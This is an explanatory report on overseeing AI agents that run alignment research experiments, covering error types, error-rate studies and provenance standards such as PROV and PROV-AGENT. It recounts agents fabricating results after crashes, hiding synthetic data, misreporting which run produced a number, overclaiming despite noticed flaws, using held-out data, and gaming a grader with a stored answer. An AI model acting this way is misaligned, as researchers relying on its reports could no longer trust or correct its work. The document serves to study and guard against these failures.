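# Overseeing AI agents that carry out alignment research experiments

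## What agents do in an alignment experiment

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. In much of this work, researchers run experiments in which they change a model, or how they train it, and measure whether its behaviour improves. They now hand a large part of that work to AI agents, which edit the code, launch the training, sort the results and help write the report. Overseeing these agents means keeping records and making checks that let a person decide whether to believe the results. The usual worry is ordinary error, such as a mistake in a data file or an overly optimistic choice of which number to report, which can spoil an experiment even when every program finishes normally.

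An *agent* is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps. It opens files, edits them, runs commands, reads the output and chooses its next action. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) does not count a system as a research agent if a person chooses every action within a stage of research. An agent's *trajectory* is the full step-by-step record of what it read, wrote and did. The trajectory from an afternoon's work can run to thousands of lines, while the agent's closing summary is a paragraph or two, and a busy researcher will mostly read the summary.

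### From idea to report

Take sycophancy as the behaviour under study. It is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by dropping a correct answer as soon as the user objects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides AI research into six phases, using a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI. In a sycophancy experiment they would look roughly like this:

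1. Decide. The team picks a question: does it help to train the model on conversations in which an assistant politely sticks to a right answer?
2. Design. The team chooses a measure, say the percentage of test questions on which the model keeps its correct answer under pressure. It also chooses a *baseline* for comparison, here the same model without the new training.
3. Build. Someone writes the training code, the conversations and the test.
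4. Run. The team trains the model and puts the test questions to it.
5. Analyse. A program, or a second language model acting as judge, marks the answers. The team then asks whether the gap to the baseline is larger than chance would produce.
6. Communicate. The team writes up the result and recommends what to do with it.

A *run* is one execution of the experiment with fixed code, data, settings and seed. The *seed* is a number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the order of the training examples. Changing the seed slightly changes the resulting model and its score, so a single run is weak evidence, and careful teams do several runs with different seeds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its tests, reports most of its headline results as averages over 5 trials and one coding benchmark as an average over 25. Those trials repeat the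 test on one finished model. An experiment on training has to repeat the training as well, which takes far more computing and is the first step a hurried team will skip.

*Held-out data* are test data that the team keeps from whoever develops the method. Without them, an agent that tries many variations of the method on the same questions will tend to find one that works on those questions and few others.

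*Version control* is software that stores the history of a project's files. Each saved snapshot is a *commit*, with an identifier, an author, a date and usually a short message. If the team records which commit each run started from, anyone can later recover the exact code. But if an agent edits a file and launches a run before committing the edit, the code that produced the result may be lost within an hour.

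Outsiders often cannot get this material. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that code was publicly available for 83%, but the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%.

### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A team asks a group of agents to find a training method that makes a small language model less sycophantic. The score is the percentage of test questions on which the model keeps a correct answer after the user disputes it. The baseline scores 60.0. When the team repeats the baseline with other seeds, the scores vary around 60.0 with a *standard deviation* of 1.5 points, so about two thirds fall between 58.5 and 61.5.

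The agents try 40 configurations, running each one once. A *configuration* specifies how many training conversations to use, how strongly each one should change the model, and how many times to go through them. In their report, the agents claim that the new method raises the score to 63.2.

A reader of that report may well be convinced by the 3.2-point improvement, which is a little more than twice the standard deviation. Every figure in the report may be correct, but it doesn't mention the other 39 runs. The reader also can't tell whether the same code produced the 63.2 and the 60.0, or whether the agents chose settings by their scores on the final test questions.

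### Refactoring, pruning and reviewing

Agents can take part in all six phases, but three jobs deserve separate attention because people readily delegate them and mistakes in them are easy to miss.

*Refactoring* means reorganising code without changing what it does. Research code usually begins as a quick script for one question, and over time it can accumulate near-copies, outdated libraries and settings typed directly into the code. An agent can merge the copies, update the libraries and make the code run faster. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report in which OpenAI and academic partners used agents to update and speed up ageing scientific programs. Much of the work moved from writing code to verifying results.

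Verification takes so long because a refactor can change the experiment without breaking the program. Suppose the old sycophancy script cut conversations off after 2,000 words, but the new one cuts them off after 1,000 because that is the new library's default. In long conversations the user's objection comes near the end, so the shorter limit removes it from the training data. Or suppose the new grading code treats the phrase "you're right" as a sign of caving in. It will wrongly penalize a model that replies "you're right to check, but the answer is still 7". Neither error causes a crash that would prompt someone to investigate, and a three-point change in the score looks like a finding.

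Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 gives an example of how much the code around a model can affect its score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, Anthropic measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex at 57.5% in one *harness* (the program that feeds tasks to a model and carries out its commands) and 64.7% in another. Engineers built the two harnesses separately and nobody expected them to be equivalent, so the 7.2-point gap is not an estimate of what a careless refactor does. But the model was the same in both harnesses, and the gap is still more than twice the improvement claimed in the invented report.

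*Pruning* means deciding which results to keep, follow up and report. Some pruning is necessary, because out of 40 runs a few will have crashed, one will have used the wrong data file, and a table of all 40 would be too long. So the agent deletes failed runs, stops unpromising ones early, repeats one that looks odd and picks a handful for the write-up. This selection changes what the remaining results mean. The best of 40 attempts is a different kind of evidence from a single attempt, even when both score 63.2. An agent can also invent a reason for dropping a run after seeing its score ("training looked unstable"), or give the new method 40 attempts and the baseline only one. Deleting a run's files produces no error message that would reveal the problem.

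The temptation to give only the best score also exists in ordinary reporting. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, Opus 4.6 scored 59.5% at its maximum effort setting and 62.7% at the next setting down. Anthropic put the lower score in its table and the higher one in a footnote. An agent told to report the best score could have accurately given 62.7% and left out the lower score.

*Reviewing* means reading an experiment and judging whether its conclusion follows. A reviewing agent may check a code change before it enters the shared project, compare the settings in the logs with those in the write-up, or comment on the statistics. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to the company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company ran this reviewer on past code changes and estimated that it would have stopped about a third of the bugs that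 had led to incidents on claude.ai. Human reviewers had already missed those bugs, so this is a real gain, but the tool would still have missed about two thirds of them.

Those bugs were also easier to count, because each had caused an incident that somebody noticed. A marking error in a sycophancy test causes no incident, and if the reviewing agent misses it, the review makes matters worse because people now treat the result as checked. A reviewer that receives only the write-up can do little more than check it for internal consistency. Review can also introduce errors when the reviewing agent objects to a correct step and the experimenting agent changes it to comply, so that the next run contains the mistake. A log entry of "no problems found" doesn't show how carefully the reviewer looked.

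### How far laboratories rely on agents

The companies' own documents from 2026 describe heavy and fast-growing use of agents. In mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every human workday in its research organisation. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), citing OpenAI's November follow-up report, gives a figure of 5.7 per researcher for October. OpenAI also estimated that in October agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a human two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would account for part of the rise.

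Agents' performance varies widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from the same OpenAI data that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and weak research judgement.

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that entered Anthropic's codebase. The Rundown AI cites a later Anthropic estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. In that estimate, leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the underlying ratings came from Claude itself. This shift includes alignment research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents proposed, ran and analysed their own experiments on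 small models. OpenAI's staff still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, and Anthropic wrote in July that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers".

Success rates like these can include sessions with silent errors. Anthropic has a Claude judge mark a coding session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked and needed no correction. By that measure, Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May. But users correct only the errors they notice. If a refactor halves the length of the training conversations and the user doesn't notice, the judge may well count the session as a success.

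Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had chosen a direction that turned out to be a detour, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that knew how each session ended preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the human's move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A current model can therefore often improve on a researcher's bad decision, but it would also often worsen a good one. This is a drawback in an agent that decides which of 40 results deserves a second look.

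### When the model works on its own tests

Reliance on agents is clearest in the tests that a developer runs on a new model before release. Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4.6 system card that its staff had used the model "extensively" to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The company warned that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

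Anthropic did not think this posed a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it considered its training methods unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own and had found no evidence of such goals. This is a reasonable response to concerns about sabotage, but a well-meaning model asked to fix a failing evaluation could still do so by changing what the evaluation measures.

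Such a mistake matters because people act on the numbers. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams at Anthropic tested the model for dangerous capabilities and wrote a report, which a separate team criticised. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer then decided which safety standard the model required. Anthropic's behavioural tests found that some kinds of misconduct, including skill at concealing sabotage, had increased since the previous model. The company released the model after judging that no increase was large enough to affect the decision. That judgment depended on measurements, and a fault in the marking code could make them too high or too low.

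In most fields, some later test catches a wrong result. A drug fails in a larger trial, or customers complain that a product does not work. Alignment researchers sometimes get that kind of correction. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts how limited internal use of a new long-running model revealed failures that the company's pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had seen. But users could see those failures. A model that gives in to its users a little too often is pleasant to use, so few of them will complain. If the team in the invented example believes its 63.2 and trains the next model by the new method, it will already have accepted the sycophancy score, which may be the only measurement that could have shown that the method does nothing.

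## The kinds of error research agents make, and how often

The 63.2 figure in the invented report could mislead readers in at least seven ways, and a checker would have to look in a different place for each.

- *Fabrication* is reporting a result that no run produced. The training run crashes, and the agent puts 63.2 in the table anyway.
- *Misattribution* is reporting a real number for the wrong experiment, metric or run. Configuration 17 scored 63.2, but the report describes configuration 23.
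- *Selective reporting* is reporting favourable results without saying how many others there were. The agents give the best of 40 runs and leave out the other 39.
- *Overclaiming* is drawing a conclusion that the results do not support. After one run on one small model, the agents write that the method makes language models less sycophantic.
- *Test-data leakage* happens when test data, or information about them, get into the development of the method. The agents settle the number of training conversations by looking at scores on the final test questions.
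- *Misuse of metrics* is relying on a measure that does not fit the claim. The marking program looks for the correct answer anywhere in the reply, so it passes a model that repeats the answer and then takes it back.
- *Metric gaming*, also called reward hacking, is raising a score in ways that do not serve the purpose it stands for. In the sycophancy test the user is always wrong, so a model trained never to change its mind would score close to 100 and be worse to work with.

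One number can have several of these faults. For example, it has three if the agents report only the best of 40 runs, choose that run by its score on the final test questions, and present the result as a general finding.

### Validity, faithful reporting and reproducibility

Anyone deciding whether to rely on the 63.2 figure needs to check separately whether the work was valid, whether the agents reported it faithfully, and whether someone else can reproduce it.

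Leakage, misused metrics and gaming invalidate the work itself, even if the report describes every step accurately. Fabrication, misattribution, selective reporting and overclaiming are faults in the report, and the experiments behind it may have been sound.

Reproducing a result does not show that it is valid. If the agents chose their settings on the final test questions, anyone who reruns the code with the same seed should get the same inflated 63.2. Conversely, a careful and honestly described run may be impossible to repeat if the exact code is gone or if, as with most of the systems Ding and colleagues examined, the developers did not release the seeds or traces.

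### Mistakes, gaming and intent

The same fault can have different causes. If some of the test questions end up among the training conversations, the agent may have merged two folders without noticing, or it may have noticed that the merge raised the score and kept it for that reason, which is gaming. The score of 63.2 is invalid either way, but the remedies differ. A check for duplicate questions catches the accident, whereas an agent that is trying to raise the score may find another way to do so once the team blocks that one. An agent could also corrupt an experiment to mislead the people who rely on it, and such sabotage calls for stronger precautions than ordinary error does.

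An agent's trajectory often helps to distinguish a mistake from gaming. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments off the list its launch script used. It then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but the program read the same list, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete. This looks like an ordinary mistake of a kind human programmers also make.

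*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gamed a task to find the variant of a quantum error-correction scheme with the lowest error rate. The agent submitted a program that printed a stored answer by default and ran the real search only if someone turned on a setting, which the grader never did. A comment in the code explained all of this. Agents can game a task openly, so a reviewer who looks only for signs of deceit could miss it.

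### Inventing results when an experiment fails

The best-known figure on fabrication, that agents produce fabricated or invalid results 80% of the time, comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, May 2025). The benchmark contains 201 research tasks collected from workshops at machine learning conferences. Its experimental stage used ten selected tasks, most of them on trustworthy AI, which were given to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, the reported results were based on synthetic or placeholder data.

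In the logs, fabrication tended to happen after a program crashed or a software package would not install. The agent generated plausible numbers and carried on, sometimes even under explicit instructions not to fabricate anything.

An *LLM judge*, a language model that grades other models' work, identified the eight cases. Human reviewers caught some of the same problems from the papers alone. One noticed that random sampling had scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. The judge found more because it could also read the code and logs. With only ten tasks, finding eight cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

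Chen and colleagues also looked at complete papers on the same ten tasks. The papers were written by their own MLR-Agent and by AI Scientist-v2, an earlier system for automating whole research projects, here running OpenAI's o4-mini. This time people verified what the LLM judges had flagged. Faked results appeared in more than half of the tasks for both systems, as did descriptions of methods the agent had never implemented. Almost all of AI Scientist-v2's papers contained both.

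When an experiment fails, an agent can admit the failure or cover it up. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, May 2026) tests which it does, using 33 tasks that nobody can honestly complete, three for each of 11 kinds of temptation. In one, the agent is asked to analyse a data file that contains column headings but no data, and the right response is to stop and explain why.

The researchers tested seven models: Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT 5.2, Kimi 2.5 Pro, GLM 5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 397B and DeepSeek V3.2. They marked 36 of 231 runs (15.6%) as explicit misconduct. Adding runs that were poorly done but not dishonest brings the total to 34.2%. Claude committed misconduct on one of 33 tasks and Kimi on 12, but Claude's one failure was serious. Given an empty file of sensor readings, it reported loading 2,400 rows and issued a maintenance schedule for machines that appeared nowhere in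 the data.

The study's original prompt forbade the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. In a follow-up on the three missing-data tasks, Yang and colleagues ran each model three times on each task with those instructions and three times without them.

| | With pressure to finish | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent completed the task with synthetic data | 36 of 63 runs | 35 of 63 runs |
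| Agent did so without disclosing it | 13 of 63 runs | 2 of 63 runs |

Removing the pressure hardly changed how often the agents made up data, but it made them much more likely to admit it. A team applies the same kind of pressure when it tells its agents to finish the sycophancy table by morning, whatever happens. The paper's abstract states that all seven models generated synthetic data "rather than acknowledging infeasibility", but in these repeated runs they did so 57% of the time.

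### Reports that do not match the work

In the studies from the second half of 2026, agents much more often did real work but misreported what they had done than invented something outright.

In *Into the Unknown* (October 2026), Lee and colleagues asked scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers, and gave 15 of these open problems to nine agents. Four agents ran on Claude models (Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5), two on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and the other three on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Each agent had to submit a paper with its code and logs. The researchers gave the agents the rules in advance, including that every number in the paper must trace to a log entry, and set no time limit.

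An LLM judge then checked each of the 135 submissions against a list of integrity conditions. Only 21 met all of them: 11 by GPT-6 Astra, six by GPT-5.6 Sol and four by Claude Opus 5.5. The other six agents had none. Among the 114 that failed, the judge recorded these faults, often several in one submission:

- The paper did not match the code (90 submissions).
- Reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence (85).
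- The paper claimed work that the agent had not completed (68).
- The agent had used held-out data during development (23).
- The code contained fixed results that the paper presented as computed (2).

This evidence does not justify Lee and colleagues' description of the failing submissions as "not honest". A paper can contradict its code because the agent changed the code late and forgot to update the paragraph describing it. The numbers may also be real. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (*Beyond fabrication*, 2026) checked a sample of claims from these papers by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agents' files, but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run.

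The agents had many chances to find such errors. Lee and colleagues read 64 trajectories, and in 58 of them the agent treated a limited check as proof that a larger requirement had been met, or accepted a result despite evidence against it.

Fei and colleagues found much the same in August 2026 with different tasks. They turned published papers from seven scientific fields into 100 research problems, withheld the published conclusions, and ran eight systems once on each problem. Six systems used Claude Code, each with a different model: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The other two were GPT-5-mini in OpenAI's Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google's Gemini CLI. A judging agent read all 800 trajectories, along with their code, data and logs, and looked for 45 kinds of failure. It found almost 16 per trajectory on average.

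The most common failure, which the judge found in 82.5% of trajectories, was that the agent noted a serious flaw in its own work but did not change its conclusion. In 78.1%, the agent overclaimed in a way that concealed negative results. In 72.1%, the code departed from the method described, and in 68.1%, the agent replaced the measure the task called for with one it could do well on.

One agent, for example, set out to show that a simple model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load better than a neural network. It reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything, and predicted only slightly better than a constant guess. The agent noticed this and called the headline finding "uninterpretable" in its own review section, but then opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure anyway.

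The rate of invented results varied far more between systems than the rate of unsupported claims, which was nearly the same in all eight. The judge found invented results in 3 of 100 trajectories for both Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, but in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. A team that moves to a stronger model can therefore expect fewer invented results, but would still need a separate check that the report matches the work. GPT-6 Astra's 11 passes out of 15 in the later study suggest that the newest models may be improving on this too.

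These percentages need some caution. The judging agent agreed well overall with expert labels on 50 trajectories (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But Fei and colleagues do not report the agreement for each kind of failure, so the 78.1% for overclaiming could be off by an unknown amount. Deciding that a conclusion goes too far is also harder than recognising a missing file.

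*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, January 2026) reports a small trial that shows one way an agent's description of its work can differ from the work itself. Agents tried to turn four machine learning ideas into finished papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the planning and evaluation, and Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, wrote and ran the experiments. Three ideas failed along the way. The fourth, on detecting attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, became a paper that the Agents4Science 2025 conference accepted.

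A main cause of all three failures was what Trehan and Chopra call *implementation drift*. One project was meant to test a new way of planning by searching a tree of possible actions. When training timed out with 1% of the steps done, the agent rewrote the script to use a simpler, standard method, which removed the idea being tested. Trehan and Chopra also saw agents fall back on outdated software, lose track of earlier decisions and declare success despite obvious failure. Other agents knew too little about the field or designed experiments that could not answer the research question.

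Four attempts are too few to estimate a rate, and people were stopping most of the failed experiments and toning down the claims in the drafts. But drift of this kind would be easy to miss in the sycophancy project. If training on the full conversations kept running out of memory, an agent might train on only the last message of each one. It would still get a score, and the report might still describe the original plan.

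### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A result can also be correct and match the logs while the explanation for it is wrong. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, June 2026) studied this by asking a coding agent to rediscover a known way of telling particles apart in a physics simulation. In 4 of 20 attempts, the agent reached a result that looked right through incorrect reasoning that broke down when conditions changed. The same thing happened in 4 of 8 attempts with two other frontier models, too few to show that those models are worse.

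In another test, Eulig gave five agents a hint that was partly false. All five rejected the false part based on the evidence, but one then defended its own choice with physics that its data contradicted. An agent that handles one claim carefully can still get another wrong through carelessness, so it is risky to trust a whole report just because the parts someone checked were sound.

The same thing could happen with the sycophancy method. Suppose it raises the score, but only because the trained model pays less attention to the user's second message, and the agents attribute the gain to greater confidence in correct answers. A rerun will reproduce the gain, but the team will wrongly expect the method to work when a user puts the objection in the first message.

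Research agents often fail to base their reasoning on the evidence they have. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes an April 2026 study in which researchers annotated every step of 619 scientific reasoning tasks. Agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks and made unsupported claims in 53%. They changed their output in response to contradictory evidence in only 26%.

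### Why the published rates differ so much

Published error rates range from 2.4% of methods (Anthropic) through 21.2% of claims (FabScore) to 99.7% of trajectories (RIDAR). The rates in the studies described above vary almost as widely.

| Study | Fault counted | Unit | Grader | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues, May 2025 | Results based on synthetic or placeholder data | Experiment (10) | LLM judge with code and logs | 80% |
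| Science News, on a study of April 2026 | Ignoring evidence at least once | Reasoning task (619) | Researchers | 68% |
| Yang and colleagues, May 2026 | Explicit misconduct | Run on an impossible task (231) | Researchers with checklists | 15.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, May 2026 | Misconduct or flawed work | Run on an impossible task (231) | Researchers with checklists | 34.2% |
| Eulig, June 2026 | Right-looking result, wrong reasoning | Attempt (20 with the main model, 8 with others) | The author | 20% and 50% |
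| Fei and colleagues, August 2026 | Overclaiming that conceals negative results | Trajectory (800) | Judging agent with all files | 78.1% |
| Fei and colleagues, August 2026 | Invented results | Trajectory (100 per system) | Judging agent with all files | 3% to 36%, depending on the system |
| Lee and colleagues, October 2026 | Failing at least one integrity condition | Paper with code and logs (135) | LLM judge, majority of four gradings | 84.4% |

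Much of the spread in reported error rates comes from whether errors are counted by claim or by paper, since one bad claim is enough to fail a paper. If an agent writes papers with 50 claims each, and every claim has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, its error rate is 3% by claim but 78% by paper (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 5.5 met 90.4% of the individual integrity conditions, but only 4 of its 15 papers met all of them. Claude Fable 5 met 66.5% of the conditions, and none of its papers passed.

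The number of papers that pass also depends on how strict the grader is. When Lee and colleagues counted a paper as passing if it met at least 90% of the conditions, passes rose from 21 to 31. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model regrade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions, and it passed twice as many as the original judge. The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same submission. Lee and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra grade 52 submissions four times each, and its four integrity verdicts agreed for 86.5% of them. For Claude Opus 5.5, tried as an alternative judge, the figure was 69.2%.

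GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine agents under test, so it graded its own papers, and it ranked them first. In the regrading by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, a judge from another company put the developers' agents in the same order. This makes favouritism less likely, but 30 papers are too few to rule it out.

The reported error rate also depends on what the grader can read. Fei and colleagues compared their judging agent, which could open every file, with a language model that read only the transcript. The agent found 80.7% of the failures that human experts had marked, and the transcript reader found 63.5%. A study that grades only finished papers will probably report a lower error rate for the same work. Yang and colleagues tried to automate their marking with language models but gave up when accuracy stayed below 85%, even with a checklist for each task.

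Every task in SciIntegrity-Bench is impossible, so its 15.6% is a rate of misconduct under temptation and not an estimate of the rate in ordinary work. A short trap can also miss a fault that appears in longer work. Three of the traps gave agents a chance to tune their methods on test data, and none of the seven models did so in 21 runs. But in *Into the Unknown*, where agents worked for hours on open problems, the judge found that they had used held-out data in 23 of 135 submissions. The 21 clean runs are also weak evidence, because an agent that tuned on test data 13% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing them. The sycophancy project, which has 40 configurations and test questions within the agents' reach, is more like the long projects than the traps.

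## Provenance: recording how a result was produced

Most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked were misattributed, and to catch that error a checker has to know which run a number came from. *Provenance* is the record of what went into an item, which process made it, and who started that process and when. For the 63.2 in the invented report, it would cover the run's training conversations, code, settings and seed; the test questions and marking program used to produce the score; and the agent or person who launched each step.

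### Logs, version control and reproducibility

A log lists events in the order they happened. The log of the 40 sycophancy runs may well contain everything needed to trace the score of 63.2, but the reader has to work out the connections. One line shows the marking program printing 63.2. A line 200 entries earlier shows a script loading a model from a folder called "latest", which two training runs were writing to at the time. A provenance record links the score directly to the model that was scored and the run that produced that model.

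Version control shows which lines changed between two commits, but by itself it doesn't show which commit a run started from, and teams usually keep large files such as trained models out of it. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, point out that a team could store full provenance in version control by setting rules for commit messages and file names. But another laboratory would have different rules, so an outsider could not search both records in the same way. Experiment trackers, programs that store the settings and scores of each run, come closer to full provenance, but they usually don't connect a run to the sentence in the report that relies on it.

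Good provenance lets someone try to reproduce a result, but the attempt may still fail, for example because the record names a commercial model that its developer has withdrawn. A rerun can also succeed when much of the history is missing. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026), which describes a workbench for AI-assisted research, reports a test in which a saved script run on its saved input reproduced two tables byte for byte. Such a match confirms that the script produces the tables, but it doesn't show whether someone tried ten other scripts first.

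### The W3C PROV model

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published PROV, a general vocabulary for provenance. It has three basic classes. An *entity* is a thing such as a data file, a version of a script, a trained model or a score. An *activity* is something that happens over a period of time, such as a training run. An *agent* is whoever or whatever bears responsibility for an activity, which can be a person or an organisation as well as an AI agent.

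Named relations connect these items, and they point backwards in time, from a result towards its origins:

- *used* links an activity to an entity it took as input.
- *wasGeneratedBy* links an entity to the activity that produced it.
- *wasDerivedFrom* links an entity to an earlier entity on which it is based.
- *wasAssociatedWith* links an activity to the agent responsible for it.

Suppose that configuration 17 produced the 63.2. In PROV terms, its history would look like this:

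1. Training run 17 *used* version 3 of the conversations, the starting model, the training code at a particular commit, and a settings file that includes the seed.
2. Model 17 *wasGeneratedBy* training run 17.
3. Test 17 *used* model 17 and the final test questions.
4. Answer file 17 *wasGeneratedBy* test 17.
5. Marking 17 *used* answer file 17 and the marking program at a particular commit.
6. The score of 63.2 *wasGeneratedBy* marking 17 and *wasDerivedFrom* answer file 17.
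7. Training run 17, test 17 and marking 17 each *wasAssociatedWith* the experimenting agent.

A checker can follow the links back from the 63.2 and from the baseline's 60.0. If they lead to different versions of the marking program, the change in marking may account for some of the 3.2-point gain. If the report wrongly attributes the 63.2 to configuration 23, the checker will find the mistake within a few steps.

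PROV has a separate relation for derivation because an activity can use a file without the result depending on it. For example, the marking program might open last week's answers only to check their format. *AIPOCH Open-Science* similarly distinguishes between files that a researcher attached to a request, files that the software opened, and files that demonstrably affected the calculation. If a record merges the three, a checker could conclude that the agent trained on the new conversations when it had only received them.

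The seven statements leave out the other 39 runs, which is a serious gap. Following the links back from the 63.2 doesn't lead to those runs, because the score does not derive from them. They enter the graph only if the team also records the choice of winner as an activity: selection 1 *used* 40 scores, and the decision to report configuration 17 *wasGeneratedBy* selection 1. That record would also expose test-data leakage if the 40 scores came from the final test questions.

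### The plan and the record of what ran

Before an experiment, the team or the agent usually writes down a *workflow*, the steps to carry out and how they depend on one another. This plan needs a separate record from what ran, because a plan to train configuration 17 with three seeds is not evidence that three runs took place. P-Plan, an extension of PROV, links each planned step to its execution, if there was one.

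The record of planned experiments should not come from the same source as the record of experiments run. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Fable 5's completion check failed to detect four missing experiments because it read the same list as the launch script. Comparing the runs with the original plan would have revealed the omission.

*AIPOCH Open-Science* tested whether such distinctions survive when one researcher passes a project to another. The test session contained an incorrect first result, a correction checked by a reviewer, a later unchecked revision, and a planned step that had not been run. The session was exported twice, once in full and once with some contents left out, and both packages were imported into other projects. In both cases the review stayed attached to the correction and did not carry over to the later revision. Withheld material appeared as unavailable,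 so a recipient would not mistake it for material that had never existed.

Their packages build on RO-Crate, a format for bundling research files with a machine-readable description of what the files are and how they relate. Workflow Run RO-Crate is a set of extensions for describing how computations were run. These formats make records easier to exchange, but they can describe only what the original software captured.

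Tying each review to a specific version of the code matters a great deal when agents edit quickly. If a researcher approves the marking program on Monday and an agent changes it on Tuesday, the approval applies only to the old version, so a label on the file that reads only "reviewed" would be misleading.

### When a model chooses the next step

In a conventional workflow, a person has written the sequence of steps into a program, so anyone can read the program to find out why step B followed step A. An agent chooses its steps as it works. It might read the results of run 12, cancel run 13 and double the number of conversations for run 14, and the reasons would not be recorded in the training code.

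*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026), a review of how AI changes scientific computing, distinguishes four levels of AI involvement. At the lowest level, a model performs a fixed step, such as classifying images. At the second, it chooses between alternatives that someone has laid out in advance. At the third, it repeatedly reshapes the project by creating, cancelling and reprioritising tasks. At the fourth, the model itself is retrained on the results as the project goes on. The sycophancy agents belong at the third level because they decide which runs to carry out.

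For choices like these, the team needs *decision provenance*, a record of why the work took one path and not another. At a minimum, Alnasir would record the version of the model that made the decision, the information it had, the rule or threshold it applied, and the path that followed. If the model states its confidence, the record may need to include that too. For the cancellation of run 13, the record would include the agent's model version, the training curves it had read, a rule such as "stop any run that trails the baseline after a fifth of the training", and the cancellation itself. The rule is easy to leave out, but without it nobody can check whether the agent let run 17 continue even though it was also trailing at that point.

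*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover AI agents, which become one type of PROV agent. Each tool use and each call to a language model is an activity. The model call *used* a prompt and a particular model, and the record gives the model's name, provider and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the output varies. The response *wasGeneratedBy* the call. If the tool relied on the response, another PROV relation, *wasInformedBy*, connects the tool's activity to the call. These records are in the same graph as the ordinary data and computing tasks, so an investigator can trace a damaged output back through the agent's decision to the data behind it.

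Programmers add a short marker to each tool's code, and tracking software then records the tool's inputs and outputs every time the tool runs. A similar wrapper around the language model saves its prompts and responses. The record therefore does not depend on the agent to describe its own work.

Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors collect data on each printed layer, a physics model predicts how different settings would affect the next layer, and a scoring program rates the settings. An agent using GPT-4o then chooses among them. Its decision for one layer feeds into its decision for the next, so a single mistake can spread through the whole object.

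Five example searches show how the graph can be used. One traces a decision back to the first sensor reading, and another retrieves the prompt and response behind a surprising choice. The most useful one for alignment research traces a faulty item back to the cause and forward to everything the fault affected. If the sycophancy team discovered that version 3 of the conversations contained test questions, the forward search would list every run that used the file and every resulting score.

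This was a preliminary demonstration. The live link from the sensors to the simulation was still under development, and the searches ran on a workflow built to resemble the planned one. Souza and colleagues showed that the questions can be answered using the graph, but did not measure whether people found more errors with it than without it.

### Making claims part of the record

A provenance graph that ends at the score leaves out the claim that a reader will rely on. Yin and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory propose extending the record to individual claims, giving each one its own identifier, just like a data file or a trained model.

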